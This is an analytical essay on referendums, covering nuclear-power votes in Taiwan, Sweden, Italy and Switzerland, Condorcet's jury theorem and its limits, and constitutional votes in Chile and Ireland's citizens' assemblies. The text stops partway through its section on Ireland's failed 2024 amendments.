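Between the two votes, the Yes side gained about 3.1 million votes and the No side about 3.0 million. The additional votes split almost evenly, so the second proposal passed with a smaller share of the vote than the first, which had failed. The questions differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable. But both of Taiwan's successful pro-nuclear referendums took place on the day of local elections, and neither of the failed ones did.

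### Questions of fact and questions of value

Voters had to judge, at a minimum, the risk of an accident, the waste, the price of electricity, and the kind of society that would come with the technology. These judgments all involved both facts and values, in different proportions.

The chance of an accident is a technical question, but two people who both accept a 6% chance of evacuating a region can reasonably vote differently because they weigh that risk differently against cheaper or cleaner electricity. It also matters who bears the risk. A narrow majority of respondents in the Demopolis poll wanted nuclear plants, but most opposed one near their own homes. In Hengchun, the township that hosts Maanshan, 60.7% of voters backed the restart in 2025, but only 6,830 of 24,992 eligible residents voted. One resident told Focus Taiwan he suspected that plant workers had skewed the result.

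Plutonium-239, one of the long-lived substances in spent fuel, has a half-life of 24,100 years. Sweden is building a bedrock repository meant to isolate its spent fuel for 100,000 years, by which time about 6% of the plutonium will remain. Geologists can estimate whether the rock and the copper canisters will hold, but they have no special authority on whether people may leave such a hazard to descendants who never used the electricity and never had a vote. Swedish law at least gave the host municipality a veto, and its council approved the repository in 2020.

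Price looks like the most technical of the four, and voters would struggle to judge it. In NDTV Profit's *Taiwan Voters Back Nuclear Revival In Referendum To End Phaseout*, an energy analyst says that restarting a Taiwanese plant would be cheaper than the alternatives, even after refurbishment. In Bluewin's *National Council wants no new nuclear power plants for now*, a Swiss member of parliament argues that new plants could not compete for years without subsidies. Both could be right, because refurbishing an existing plant is very different from building a new one.

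The argument about nuclear power's effect on society was fiercest in the 1970s. In *The Nuclear State* (1977), the journalist Robert Jungk warned that a country with plutonium to guard would need secrecy, surveillance and heavy policing. That prediction has not held up well, since Sweden and Switzerland have run reactors for about half a century and are still liberal democracies. Many opponents also wanted small, local energy sources because they disliked large organisations in general, a preference that does not depend on whether Jungk was right.

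A Yes or No ballot on nuclear power does not separate questions of value for voters from questions of fact for engineers. Whether a plant is "safe enough" depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and an engineer who certifies a plant has to make that judgment or take it from someone else. The Swiss came closest to a workable division of labour in 2017, when they voted to ban new plants and left regulators to decide when each existing plant had become unsafe.

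### What a ban and a building programme leave behind

Repealing a ban on nuclear power may not bring closed plants back into use, though supporters often call a ban the cautious choice because a later parliament can repeal it. Taiwan's state power company hopes to restart two of its closed plants but has given up on the oldest because the equipment has aged too badly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). The 2028 date for the No. 3 plant, Maanshan, which closed only in May 2025, is a best case. Focus Taiwan's *Mothballed Taiwan nuclear power plant's safety check could take years* (2025) quotes the economics minister as saying that inspections could take from 18 months to six years.

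The delay is longer for countries that have to build again. Italy's energy minister has named 2033 or 2034 as a possible date for the first new plants, more than 40 years after the last old ones closed. Swiss opponents say new reactors might not be ready before 2050, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. These dates suggest that a country can still return to nuclear power after a ban, but that doing so can take decades.

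No later vote can undo the waste that nuclear plants have already produced. Italy gave up nuclear power after 1987 and still has no permanent site for the waste from its four plants. *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), an account of the new law by the Italian fact-checker Pagella Politica, explains that none of the places judged suitable for a national repository has agreed to host it. A severe accident could also make land uninhabitable for generations, which no law can reverse.

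So far this favours the ban. But a ban also has permanent effects when fossil fuels replace nuclear power, as they largely did in Taiwan, where gas and coal produced 83% of electricity in 2025. Maanshan's two reactors could generate about 15 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from gas emits roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, some of which will stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Generating it at Maanshan would produce about 40 tonnes of spent fuel, which is far more dangerous per tonne but stays in one known place.

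A society therefore cannot settle the question by choosing whichever option is reversible, but it can make a smaller commitment. Sweden's voters accepted twelve reactors at once, along with decades of waste, whereas a licence for one plant commits a country to much less. The Swiss limited a ban in a similar way in 1990, when they voted to stop new plants for only ten years, so those who supported the moratorium knew when it would end. In 2003 Swiss voters rejected an extension.

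### Whether the reversals show that the votes failed

By late 2026 only Austria still clearly stood by its original decision. Sweden removed the limit on the number of its reactors from January 2024. On 23 September 2026 Italy's parliament gave final approval to a law that gives the government twelve months to write rules for new reactors. The law does not authorize any plant or choose a site. In September, two months before the referendum, Taiwan's nuclear regulator approved a plan for restarting Maanshan, though the plant still needs further safety approval. In June the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban on new plants. Its lower house had earlier sent the bill back by 100 votes to 97 and asked what new plants would cost the state.

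The earlier voters were not necessarily wrong, because a decision that is reasonable when voters make it can become unreasonable 20 years later as circumstances change. Few Austrians or Italians were thinking about carbon dioxide in 1978 or 1987, and no Italian in 2011 could have weighed the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Taiwan's opposition parties defended their proposal in 2026 partly by pointing to the electricity demand of the artificial intelligence industry, which hardly anyone had anticipated when the phase-out began.

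Such a vote is better read as authorizing a policy for a time. Italy's Constitutional Court has partly addressed how long. In August 2011, two months after voters repealed rules on privatising local services, the government brought most of them back by decree. The court struck down the new rules in 2012. Ferri explains in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore* that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed until the "political framework" or the facts change, and that this limit cannot last forever because voters may change their minds.

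The Meloni government seems to pass this test easily. Fifteen years and several elections have passed since the 2011 vote, and the government argues that safer reactor designs have made the 1987 vote obsolete. Alfiero Grandi, a campaigner against the law, replies in *Il testo dell'audizione di Alfiero Grandi* (2026) that the new reactors still rely on fission. He is right that the technology is less new than its supporters suggest, but a change in the political framework may be enough even without new technology.

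His other complaint, in *Approvata la legge delega per il ritorno al nucleare in Italia* (2026), is harder to dismiss. He asks whether the people count only when they agree with the government, which has not promised to consult them a third time. Opponents can collect signatures for a referendum to repeal the law, but the result would count only if more than half the electorate voted, and no repeal referendum between 2012 and 2025 reached that turnout. The government can therefore overturn two popular votes without winning a third, unless its opponents win a repeal referendum with enough turnout.

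Sweden's parliament also reversed course without another referendum. That is easier to defend, because the 1980 vote was advisory and eight general elections had passed by 2010. But those elections covered many issues, and Swedes who had voted for Line 3 never got to vote separately on nuclear power again.

Taiwan's government has shown that officials can also frustrate a vote without reversing it. After voters repealed the 2025 deadline in 2018, the economics minister announced that no plant would run longer anyway, citing "strong public objection". This was legal, since the vote had removed the deadline but did not require any plant to stay open. After the 2026 vote, the cabinet said it respected the result, but that a restart required guaranteed safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus. The first two conditions are reasonable, but it is hard to see what would count as social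 consensus if a lead of nearly three million votes does not. ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición* (2026) adds that a 2002 environmental law still contains the goal of a nuclear-free homeland, which the referendum did not repeal.

Switzerland is handling its reversal best. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* (2026), opponents of lifting the ban gathered more than 125,000 signatures, forcing a vote on 28 February 2027. The electorate that imposed the ban, changed by ten years of deaths and new voters, will decide whether to keep it. Even if voters lift the ban, any company that wants to build a plant will need a general licence from the government and parliament, and opponents can force a referendum on that as well.

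## Can a large electorate be right about a technical question no one has faced before?

Most people who voted on nuclear power had no training in engineering or geology. One reason to trust them anyway is that there were so many of them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries showing that, under certain conditions, a large group is almost certain to reach the right answer even if each member does only slightly better than a coin toss. Many epistemic democrats, who defend democracy because it tends to produce correct decisions, regard this theorem as their best argument, but it is much less useful for a question that nobody has faced before.

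### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n people vote on two options, exactly one of which is correct, and that n is odd, so there can't be a tie. Each person votes for the correct option with the same probability p, which is called her competence. The votes are independent, meaning that learning whether one person voted correctly gives no information about anyone else's vote. The probability that the majority is right is then

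P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, p^k is the probability that k particular people get it right, and (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability that everyone else gets it wrong. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The sum starts at (n + 1)/2 because that is the smallest majority. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the sum is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so the group does a little better than any one of them.

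Under Condorcet's theorem, if each voter's probability p of being right is above one half, the probability P(n) that a majority of n voters is right rises towards 1 as n grows, and if p is below one half, P(n) falls towards 0. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give the figures for 101 and 1,001 voters at p = 0.51, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.49 |
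|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

A proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows why adding voters can improve a group's decision. Two new voters can change the result only when the others are split by a single vote. They correct the decision if the group was wrong by one vote and both of them are right, and they spoil it if the group was right by one vote and both of them are wrong. The ratio of the first probability to the second is p to 1 − p, where p is each voter's chance of being right. When p is 0.51, that ratio is only 51 to 49, but the advantage accumulates over the thousands of pairs that make up a large electorate. When p is 0.49, each added pair makes the electorate less likely to be right.

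So before anyone can use the theorem to defend a referendum, they need to know which side of one half p is on.

### Nobody has a record from which to measure competence

A weather forecaster's competence is easy to measure because she makes a forecast every day and people can see whether it rained. Distinguishing a competence of 0.51 from a coin toss takes about 10,000 comparable questions, because with fewer, luck could easily explain the extra percentage point. No electorate has voted on that many comparable questions, and for an unprecedented question there are no earlier comparable votes to check.

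Whether people are competent on a broader class of questions depends on which class one picks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. They are probably right more often than wrong across all the yes-or-no questions they meet, but wrong more often than right about the confusing ones. A vote on burying nuclear waste for 100,000 years could count as a question about engineering or as one about predicting the distant future, and there is no reason to expect voters to be right equally often on both kinds of question.

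The result of the vote does not reveal p either. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities*, point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the theorem's assumptions imply an average competence of about 0.60 or about 0.40, without showing which. They think that narrowing the choice to two values is a real help. That seems right for a landslide, at least for someone who doubts that voters do much worse than a coin toss, but it helps little when the result is close. On the same assumptions, British voters in 2016 had an average competence of either 0.519 or 0.481, and both figures are plausible.

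### Millions of voters can share one mistake

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because voters read the same newspapers and the newspapers interview the same experts.

The theorem can fail even if only a few voters follow the same source. Suppose that each voter follows one source, such as a broadcaster, a party leader or a chatbot, with probability q, and otherwise judges independently, with probability p of being right. When the source is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores it and judges correctly, which has probability (1 − q) × p. With p = 0.51, this falls below one half once q exceeds about 2%, so if more than one voter in fifty follows the source, a very large electorate will almost certainly be wrong whenever the source is. With p = 0.6, the threshold is one voter in six. *Majority Correctness in Social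 Networks* (2026) credits Boland and colleagues (1989) with showing that one influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group becomes.

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann reply in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) that following opinion leaders can make an electorate more accurate, if the leaders know more than their followers and there are enough of them. The theorem applies to the leaders too. If voters divide themselves equally among 11 independent leaders who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. With 101 such leaders, it is right 98% of the time. This is a good defence of taking cues on familiar questions, where leaders have different experience. On a new question, the leaders may all be relying on the same few reports, in which case their judgments would not be independent.

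In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) revise the theorem to allow for shared evidence. They imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to one another, but most of them make the same mistake because they all use the same theories and read the same published accounts, which make the banks look healthier than they are.

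Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore treat votes as independent only once everything the voters have in common is held fixed. They call the correct answer, together with all these shared influences, "the problem". Competence now varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on easy ones, where the shared evidence points the right way, and below one half on difficult ones, where it misleads. They also assume that voters are at least as likely to face a problem on which their competence is, for example, 0.6 as one on which it is 0.4, and likewise for every such pair. Given these assumptions, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but the probability that the majority is right no longer approaches 1. It approaches

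Pr(p > 1/2) + ½ × Pr(p = 1/2)

If 80% of the problems economists face are easy and the rest are difficult, even an unlimited number of economists will be right only 80% of the time.

This makes a large difference when voters are only slightly better than chance. Suppose the public evidence on a question has a 60% chance of pointing the right way and a 40% chance of misleading. If each voter is right with probability 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, each is right 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51% of the time overall, just like the voters in the table. But the majority of 10,001 such voters is right only 60% of the time, instead of 98%. The figure is the same for 1,001 voters and for 30 million. Beyond the first thousand or so, adding voters only makes it more certain that the majority will follow the evidence, even when it misleads.

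The same arithmetic applies when p is fixed but unknown. An observer who is 60% confident that p is above one half should be about 60% confident that a huge electorate is right.

Large groups can do worse than small ones if the assumption about pairs fails. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter has a 99% chance of being right on easy problems, which make up half of the total, and a 49% chance on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A huge electorate gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time.

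They defend their assumption by saying that good economists find most problems easy. That is plausible for a typical run of problems, but less so for problems chosen because nobody has faced them before, since shared theories are least tested on those. I don't know of any evidence on whether most of these new problems are easy.

### When there is no single correct answer

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. The assumption is harmless for some questions, such as whether the reactor at Zwentendorf would have had a serious accident, because the answer didn't depend on what Austrians thought. But as the nuclear votes showed, people who agree about the size of a risk can disagree about whether to accept it, and neither side has to be mistaken.

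The theorem can still apply if "correct" means "better for most of the voters". Each voter then has to judge only what is good for her, and the majority can pick the correct option without anyone trying to identify it. But a small advantage in competence then has much less effect. Suppose that a change would be better for 55% of people, and that each person judges her own interest correctly with probability 0.51. The expected Yes vote is 0.55 × 0.51 + 0.45 × 0.49 = 50.1%. With 10,001 voters, the majority picks the option that is better for most people only 58% of the time. Getting back to 98% requires about a million voters. Most countries have at least that many, so this would matter little if their errors were independent. But the theorem also doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain or lose.

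A transformative choice also makes the correct answer harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this answer has to be independent of the process by which the group decides. But if living under a new arrangement changes what people value, the change may be better for most of them by the preferences they have when they vote and worse by those they have 20 years later, or the reverse. An electorate could then be right by one standard and wrong by the other, and no number of votes can determine which standard to use.

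### More than two options, and strategic voters

Few hard decisions have only two options. List and Goodin prove that the theorem still holds with more than two, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Voters can even be wrong most of the time. If 1,001 voters each choose the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins the most votes 96.5% of the time. List and Goodin also show that the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows. This result assumes that voters disagree only because some of them are mistaken, whereas the three groups in the Brexit example wanted different things.

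The extension helps only if someone puts the correct option on the ballot as a separate choice, and no voting rule can select an outcome that nobody has thought of. Suppose the government combines the two wrong options under one name. If the voters who would have picked either now pick the combination, each voter chooses it with probability 0.60, and the correct option is almost certain to lose. "Leave" in 2016 was a combined option of this kind, though people dispute whether Remain was the correct answer.

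The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this may be irrational even for jurors who all want the right verdict. Suppose a jury has to be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote guilty, and if they do, the defendant probably is guilty. So a juror with doubts has a reason to vote guilty anyway. If all the jurors reason this way, they may convict innocent people more often than they would under majority rule, and enlarging the jury doesn't remove the risk.

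This is a stronger objection to very high thresholds than to large electorates. The chance that one ballot decides a national referendum is tiny, so even a slight preference for voting sincerely will usually outweigh any strategic reason to vote otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strategic voting may be largely a product of models that assume voters care only about the result.

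### Brennan's case against ignorant voters

Because each voter has only a tiny chance of deciding the result, people also have little reason to study the question. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan builds on this point by comparing uninformed voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. He argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept the verdict, and that citizens likewise have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently. He thinks societies should be willing to try epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

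Epistemic democrats often argue that ignorance is harmless in a large group. If 90% of voters guessed at random, their votes would roughly cancel out, and the informed 10% would decide the result. Brennan answers that real voters' errors are systematic. Weeks before the Brexit referendum, for example, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked a sample of British adults what share of the population came from other EU countries. The true figure was about 5%, but the average guess was 15%. Intending Leave voters guessed 20% on average, and intending Remain voters guessed 10%. Both groups overestimated the figure, so their errors did not cancel out.

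However, getting such facts wrong does not always change how people vote. In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing, very technical insurance proposals. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 Los Angeles voters as they left the polls, asking what the proposals contained and which ones the insurance industry supported (*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, 1994). Voters who knew little about the contents but knew where the industry stood voted much like the well-informed. This shortcut worked because insurers could predict fairly well which proposals would cost them money, but when an issue is completely new, interest groups may be guessing too.

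*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) offers Brennan some mathematical support. For independent voters, and before anyone has evidence about their competence, the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold unless better-informed votes count for more. The ideal weights are known. If voters are independent and each option is equally likely to be correct at the outset, a voter with competence p should get a weight proportional to

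log(p / (1 − p))

A voter who is right 90% of the time should therefore count more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. A voter who is right half the time should count for nothing, and one who is right less often than that should have her vote counted in reverse.

Nobody can calculate these weights without knowing each person's p, and on an unprecedented question even the experts have no record from which to estimate it. Experts may also do poorly on more familiar questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that they predicted events in their own fields hardly better than events outside them, and less accurately than simple statistical rules. They did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing,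 so some knowledge helped.

This is a good reply to epistocracy as a general scheme, but it doesn't show that experts and the public are equally reliable on every question. No country comparable to Britain had left the EU by 2016, yet economists' forecasts were roughly right because the general effects of trade barriers were well known. Many unprecedented decisions have familiar parts like this, and the public has good reason to listen to experts on those parts but much less reason to do so on the rest. A test of general knowledge would not identify who has better judgment about the unfamiliar parts, and it might well select people who all learned the same theories at the same universities.

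The philosopher David Estlund makes a different objection. He accepts that some people are more competent than others, but argues that no one can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone excluded from power could reasonably refuse to be ruled by the rest.

### Whether diversity and deliberation help

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the better argument for relying on many people is that they think differently from one another. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a group searches for the best of many solutions. Each member uses her own method to improve on the current solution until she can find nothing better, and the next member continues from there. The most able individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. A varied group of less able people may go further because someone can usually improve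 on the last attempt.

The model requires everyone to agree on which solution is better once they see it. That is reasonable for a group looking for the shortest route between two towns, because they can measure each route. It is much less reasonable for people deciding whether to store waste for 100,000 years, because they cannot try the options and compare the results. The model also requires members to want the same thing, so it does not apply to conflicts of value.

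Diversity may still help people list the things that could happen, which matters more on a new question. In 2016, for example, people who lived near the Irish border could readily see what leaving the EU might do to it. A varied group is more likely to include someone who notices such a possibility. But voting by itself doesn't pass her knowledge on to the others, so they have to talk to her before they vote.

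Under the classical theorem, discussion seems risky because it makes votes less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version includes discussion in the problem voters share, so its value depends on whether it turns difficult problems into easy ones. Melissa Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015) calls for more empirical testing of such claims.

Deliberative polls provide some evidence. In these polls, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, study an issue, question experts from both sides and then answer again. In 2017 South Korea's government used a version of the method to decide whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and chose 500 of those who were willing to take part. The participants had a month to read briefing material and watch lectures online, and 471 of them completed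 the final three-day meeting. The average score on an eight-question quiz rose from about three at the start to six at the end.

Their opinions changed as well. At first, 37% wanted to finish the reactors and 28% wanted to stop, with the rest undecided. In the final survey, 59.5% chose to finish them and 40.5% to stop. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted the result and construction resumed.

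So ignorance of the kind Brennan describes is partly curable, at least among a few hundred people with a month to study. That is valuable, but the quiz could only cover what somebody already knew, and a doubled score does not show that the participants were more likely to be right about how the reactors would turn out. They also all studied the same material. If it left something out, the most careful readers would be as likely to miss it as anyone else.

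### Being right and having authority

For an unprecedented question, the jury theorem implies that a large electorate will do at least as well as a small group chosen at random from it, if the available evidence is more likely to point the right way than to mislead and voters are about equally able to follow it. How well the electorate does depends on the quality of the evidence. To improve the chance of a right answer, a government should therefore fund independent research, preferably by people who start from different assumptions, before it funds efforts to raise turnout.

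The theorem doesn't give outvoted citizens a reason to change their minds. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a citizen in the minority learns that she was mistaken about what the community wants. On a factual question, she would have grounds to think she was mistaken if millions of people had each looked at the evidence independently and were known to be competent. When they have all read the same few reports, their number adds almost no evidence beyond the reports themselves. Someone who studied the Zwentendorf plant and concluded that it was safe had no reason to reconsider just because 50.5% of voters disagreed.

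A voter is bound by the result even if the majority is wrong, because authority does not depend on being right. Estlund argues that experts may know the correct answer without gaining any right to impose it, and the same holds for majorities. If voters have authority over a question that nobody can answer reliably, it has to come from something other than their accuracy, such as each person's claim to an equal say in decisions that bind them all.

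It is respectable to argue that a decision binds people because they had an equal say in it, but politicians who rely on this argument have to give up the claim that the people cannot have been wrong. They also have more reason to let voters reconsider. If there was a substantial chance that the decision was mistaken from the start, it is hard to justify treating it as final when experience starts to supply evidence that nobody had before.

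## New constitutions in Chile and constitutional change in Ireland: approving a process before approving a result

A constitution determines who may make a country's other laws and what those laws may not do. Voters who adopt one are setting the rules for later decisions, including how hard it will be to change their minds. Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship wrote Chile's present constitution in 1980. The political scientists Lautaro Cella and Eli Rau explain in Good Authority (2022) that it was designed to let the armed forces and right-wing parties veto reforms, and that some of its least democratic provisions survived until 2005. In Ireland, a 1983 referendum prevented parliament from legalising most abortions for the next 35 years.

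Both countries have since added a step before the decisive vote. Chileans voted on whether to write a new constitution before they voted on a text. Ireland's parliament asked a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot, to study the abortion clause before calling a referendum.

### Chile's three referendums

In October 2019 a 30-peso rise in Santiago's underground fares, less than ten US cents, set off mass protests against inequality and the political class. A month later President Sebastián Piñera and most parties in Congress agreed to hold one referendum on whether to write a new constitution and another on the finished text.

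| Date | Question | Yes | Voting | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2020 | Write a new constitution? | 78.3% | Voluntary | 51% |
| Sept 2022 | Adopt the first text? | 38.1% | Compulsory | 86% |
| Dec 2023 | Adopt the second text? | 44.2% | Compulsory | 84% |

In 2020 voters also decided who would write the text. By 79% to 21%, they preferred a convention of 155 directly elected members to a mixed body in which Congress would have picked half. The rules for the May 2021 election guaranteed a balance of men and women, reserved seats for indigenous peoples, and made it easy for independents to stand. Many left-wing independents won seats. *The Impact of Socio-Political Cleavages on Constitutional Referendums* (Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya, 2025) counts only 37 members from the right. Decisions needed two thirds of the Convention, so the right was short of the 52 members required to block one,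 and the other members could ignore it.

Their draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state, in which indigenous peoples would have autonomous territories and their own systems of justice. It replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber for the regions and added rights to abortion, housing and state-backed pensions. Voters rejected it by 7.9 million votes to 4.9 million.

The parties in Congress then began a second attempt without asking voters whether they still wanted a new constitution. Appointed experts wrote a draft and an elected council of 51 amended it. This time the right won 34 seats, more than the three fifths it needed to control the text. The largest party on the council, the Republicans, had opposed replacing the 1980 constitution. Voters rejected the second text too, and many on the left voted to keep the 1980 constitution after years of trying to abolish it.

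### What compulsory voting changed

Before 2012, Chileans could choose whether to register, but those who did had to vote. A reform that year registered everyone automatically and made voting voluntary. Globetrotter's *The Bewildering Vote in Chile That Rejected a New Constitution* (2022) describes how voting became compulsory for everyone on the register in the 2022 referendum, with considerable fines for not voting. About 5.5 million more people voted than in 2020.

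The Yes vote fell from about 5.9 million in 2020 to 4.9 million, so at least a million earlier supporters changed sides, spoiled their ballots or did not vote. The 5.5 million new voters therefore cannot account for the whole change, but they could have decided the outcome. The totals alone do not rule out the extreme case in which all of them voted No and the remaining voters approved the text by about two to one.

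Cella and Rau think the text would probably have lost under voluntary voting too, but by a smaller margin. The last polls put No about 12 points ahead, with 13% undecided. When voting is compulsory, undecided people who would otherwise stay at home often choose the status quo. If four in five of the undecided voted No, that would account for most of the gap between the polls and the result. Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya find that the No vote was higher in municipalities where turnout had risen more, with a correlation of 0.64, though this does not show how the new voters voted.

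The 78% who voted in 2020 to begin the process were only about 40% of eligible voters, because turnout was 51%. The 62% who later voted against the text were about 52% of eligible voters. The larger electorate had the better claim to speak for the country, and the 2020 result did not oblige anyone to accept whatever the Convention produced. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that reluctant voters spoiled a decision Chile had already made.

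### Why Chileans rejected the first text

Many commentators blamed the contents of Chile's draft constitution for its defeat. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, tested this during the campaign with an experiment inside a face-to-face national survey. Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary constitutions and picked one from each pair. The constitutions varied at random in whether the state was plurinational, how the legislature worked, who paid for pensions, and whether nature or property came first in a conflict. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each feature helped or hurt a constitution's chances.

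On average, the features taken from the real draft did little to reduce support. Respondents preferred state-backed pensions and strong environmental protection to the existing arrangements, and had no clear preference about the legislature. Even people who intended to vote No were mostly indifferent to these features, though they preferred constitutions that kept Chile a single nation.

Attitudes to the government predicted votes much better. President Gabriel Boric, who had succeeded Piñera, supported the draft and was unpopular. In the researchers' statistical models, a one-unit rise in support for the government went with a 56% increase in the probability of voting Yes, while moving one standard deviation to the left went with a 5% increase. These figures use different units, so the gap between them exaggerates the government's importance. People may also have disliked Boric partly because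 he supported the draft. The experiment covered only four features of what Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez call the longest constitution in history. It did not cover abortion, which mattered to evangelical voters, a group in which Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya found especially strong opposition.

The Convention's conduct did not help the Yes campaign. One member who had campaigned on his illness admitted that he had lied about having cancer. Confidence in the Convention fell from almost 60% in January 2022 to 40% in May. The No campaign also received 89% of private donations, according to LSE (2022).

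These explanations are compatible, and together they show a weakness in asking people to approve a text. Even with the full text available, voters can base their decision on what they think of the president or the people who wrote it. That can be reasonable, since few people can work out what several hundred articles would do, and the drafters' conduct is some evidence of the quality of their work.

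It is also easier to win support for a new constitution before it has been written. Suppose that 39 voters in 100 want a left-wing constitution, 39 want a right-wing one and 22 want to keep the old one, and that each group of reformers prefers the old constitution to the other group's. The electorate will vote 78 to 22 to begin the process, then reject either text by 61 to 39. Chileans were not divided this neatly, and many No voters seem to have been indifferent rather than hostile. But the example shows how voters can support a new constitution by a huge majority and still reject each one they are offered, without anyone changing their mind.

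### The Irish assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which recognised "the right to life of the unborn", "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (full text in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). Only another referendum could remove the amendment. In July 2016 both houses of parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider it and other subjects, such as climate change and ageing.

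The Assembly had 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members to match the census by age, sex, class and region, and all had to be on the electoral register. They received expenses but no pay, so the Assembly represented people willing to give up their weekends. Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records that 53 members were replaced while the Assembly ran. Eleven left before the final meeting on abortion, and their replacements took no part in the work on that subject.

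Laffoy described the work to a parliamentary committee in evidence published by the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament. Members met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard 25 experts, mostly on law and medicine, and were given ethical arguments from both sides. Six women affected by the amendment told their stories, and 17 campaigning groups made presentations and answered questions. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions, and members received a random sample of them.

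Members then voted in stages, with each ballot depending on the one before. On the first, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it stood. On the next, 56% voted to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 57% then chose a replacement that would explicitly leave abortion to parliament. Finally, 64% recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons, and members also voted on time limits. Larger majorities supported making it lawful for particular reasons, such as rape (89%). Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reports that the Pro Life Campaign called the Assembly a "farce" that had abandoned any pretence of balance.

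The Assembly's votes were not binding. A committee of politicians spent the autumn reviewing the evidence, and in December 2017 it recommended deleting the amendment, the option the Assembly had rejected. It also proposed allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, according to the Oireachtas's *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017). The government's final wording was closer to the Assembly's, because it replaced the amendment with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. In March 2018, eleven weeks before the referendum, the government published its plans for that law in the Department of Health's *Policy Paper Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy* (2018). On 25 May, 66% of voters voted Yes.

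The match between the Assembly's 64% and the public's 66%, which Glennon (2024) finds striking in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 90 members voting, chance could have moved the Assembly's figure by ten points in either direction. The two votes were also on different questions, since a voter could want parliament to decide about abortion without wanting it to be available on request. And the match does not show that the Assembly persuaded anyone. The Assembly's clearest effect was on the proposal, which gave politicians a detailed plan to examine and voters a definite alternative to the existing law.

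### The amendments that failed in 2024

Another Irish assembly, on gender equality, reported in 2021 and made 45 recommendations on subjects ranging from childcare to domestic violence. Two concerned passages of the 1937 constitution that base the family on marriage and refer to women's "duties in the home". The assembly wanted the constitution to protect families outside marriage and to replace the clause about women with one about care. Its chair, Catherine Day, told the broadcaster RTÉ that the new clause should use strong language that placed an obligation on the state.

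A parliamentary committee drafted wording to that effect, which would have required the state to "take reasonable measures to support care within and outside the home and Family". As Glennon explains, the government chose a weaker version, under which the state would only "strive" to support care, and only care within families. The government also proposed to protect families founded on "other durable relationships" as well as marriage, but it did not define those relationships or publish the laws it planned to change as a result.

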